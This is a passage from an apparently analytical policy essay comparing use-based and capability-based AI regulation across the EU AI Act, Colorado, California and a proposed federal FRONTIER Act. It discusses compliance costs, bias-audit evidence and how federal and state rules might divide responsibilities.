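| Hiring tool on a small model | High-risk duties from December 2027, with self-assessment | No frontier duties; Colorado's notice, explanation and review rules from January 2027 | None |
| Frontier model used only by its developer | Probably none for pure research; full model duties if it supports a service in the EU | California: framework, confidential risk summaries and incident reports | Framework, summaries and incident reports, plus a yearly audit and outside assessments; possible emergency order |
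| Frontier model released to the public | Documentation, copyright policy, testing, risk reduction and incident reports; possible withdrawal | California: the duties for internal use, plus a public transparency report | The duties for internal use, plus a public transparency report |

A released model can also move between the classes. Suppose a recruitment agency in Paris sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants. Under the EU Act, the agency has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the same duties as the start-up. The model's developer keeps its own duties and must give the agency the information it needs. An agency that did this in Denver would have to follow Colorado's notice rules, but it would have to find out for itself whether the chatbot's scores were biased.

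### The case for tiers by use

The main argument for regulating uses is that harm often depends on context. A ranking mistake is a nuisance when someone is choosing a restaurant but can cause someone to lose a home when it affects a mortgage decision. Governor Newsom relied on this point when he vetoed SB 1047. The start-up's tool could treat thousands of applicants unfairly even though it is thousands of times too small for any frontier law to cover, so a compute threshold can't replace rules on use.

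Rules on use can also build on regulators' existing expertise. A labour regulator knows what a fair hiring process looks like, and a medical regulator knows how to judge a diagnostic device, so neither needs to understand how a frontier laboratory works.

A list of high-risk uses is easiest to apply when a product has one purpose. A general-purpose model has thousands, and its developer can't predict them all. The list also works only if people are open about using the model for a listed purpose, and a criminal who wants help with a pathogen won't register as a deployer of a high-risk system.

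Companies can also dispute whether they are covered. If an employer uses a tool to rank 500 applications and a manager reads only the top 50, the employer could argue that the manager made the decision. The other 450 applicants would probably object that the tool rejected them, since nobody read their applications. Any test such as "materially influence" leads to such disputes, and the employer usually knows the most about how it used the tool.

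### The case for rules on the most capable models

Some dangers arise before a model is put to any particular use. A thief can steal a model's weights before its developer has a customer, and an agent can attack another company while its developer is still testing it. In such cases, a rule that regulates particular uses would apply too late or to the wrong person.

The EU accepted this reasoning when it added its rules for powerful models. According to the Act's recitals (the explanations at the start of the law), systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities". The text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, also states that the full range of a model's abilities may become clearer only after its release. That is a good reason to regulate the developer instead of waiting for a list of dangerous uses.

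It is also easier to supervise a few developers than millions of customers. If 100,000 businesses build on one model, fixing a dangerous flaw in the model protects all of them. Having each business find and fix the flaw itself would cost much more, and most couldn't do it.

The first objection is that a compute threshold can miss a dangerous smaller model. The EU's power to designate models partly addresses this, though the Commission has to notice the smaller model first. The second is that a developer can't foresee every context in which its model will be used. It can test whether the model will help someone make a nerve agent, but it can't easily test whether one employer's instructions will make the model unfair to older applicants.

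These objections mostly show that rules on capable models can't replace rules on use. They don't weaken the case for regulating capable models, as long as nobody treats passing a test for weapons risks as evidence that a model is suitable for use in hiring.

### Evidence on cost and effect

The EU's high-risk rules haven't taken effect and Colorado's never did, so most of the evidence on cost comes from forecasts. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs would be about 5% to 9% of the system's value.

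The total could be much higher for a company's first product. In a study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Even the lower figure is more than the typical AI system is worth. A start-up with one product could not spread that cost the way a company with fifty could. This supports the EU's decision to let more small companies use a simpler quality-management system.

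Both estimates predate the final law. According to the July amendments, the burden has been "heavier than expected", mainly because standards and authorities were late, but the amendments give no figure. This is evidence of poor preparation as much as of excessive rules, since a company can't comply cheaply with a requirement when nobody has explained how to meet it.

The EU's earlier privacy law gives some reason to worry about small companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of available apps left Google's app store after the law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. But the law covered nearly every app that handled personal data, so it probably imposed costs on more companies than the AI Act's high-risk rules do.

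There is equally little evidence on benefits. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit for certain hiring tools. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The law gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their tools are covered, which may keep compliance costs low but also limits what the law can achieve. Because of that discretion, the researchers couldn't tell how many employers had broken the law.

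Nobody has yet shown that the EU's rules for powerful models or the American frontier laws reduce serious incidents. Compliance should cost the largest developers a small share of their budgets, so the uncertainty about cost matters less for them than for a start-up with a hiring tool.

### Combining the two

The EU already combines tiers by use and capability in one law. The United States could divide them between two levels of government, with Congress regulating the development of frontier models and states regulating the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The FRONTIER Act is compatible with this division because, according to Rep. Trahan's office, it preserves state rules on the use of AI.

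A federal law could use compute to determine which models need testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards they need. If a model were very good at virology, the developer might have to block dangerous questions from the public but could let the model answer more of them for a laboratory that had proved its identity. The laboratory would also have duties, such as controlling who could log in. Safeguards would therefore vary by user, which is hard to achieve with a single duty for the whole model.

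Developer size would still be useful for setting fees, deadlines and audit frequency, but it should matter less in deciding whether a dangerous model gets an outside assessment. A small company could have a simpler assessment, or the government could pay for it.

Each side could also borrow from the other. The EU could apply its duties for models with systemic risk from the start of internal use, as California does for frontier models. American lawmakers could require developers to inform the companies that build on their models, as the EU does. An employer could learn about catastrophic risks from a transparency report under the FRONTIER Act, but the report wouldn't have to include any results on bias. The bill's preemption clause probably wouldn't stop Colorado from requiring developers to share those results with employers, because bias in hiring isn't a catastrophic risk. Developers might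 still cite the part of the clause that protects state rules on use only if those rules impose no substantive duties on developers over training or evaluation. Congress could prevent that dispute by stating that this limit applies only to catastrophic risk.
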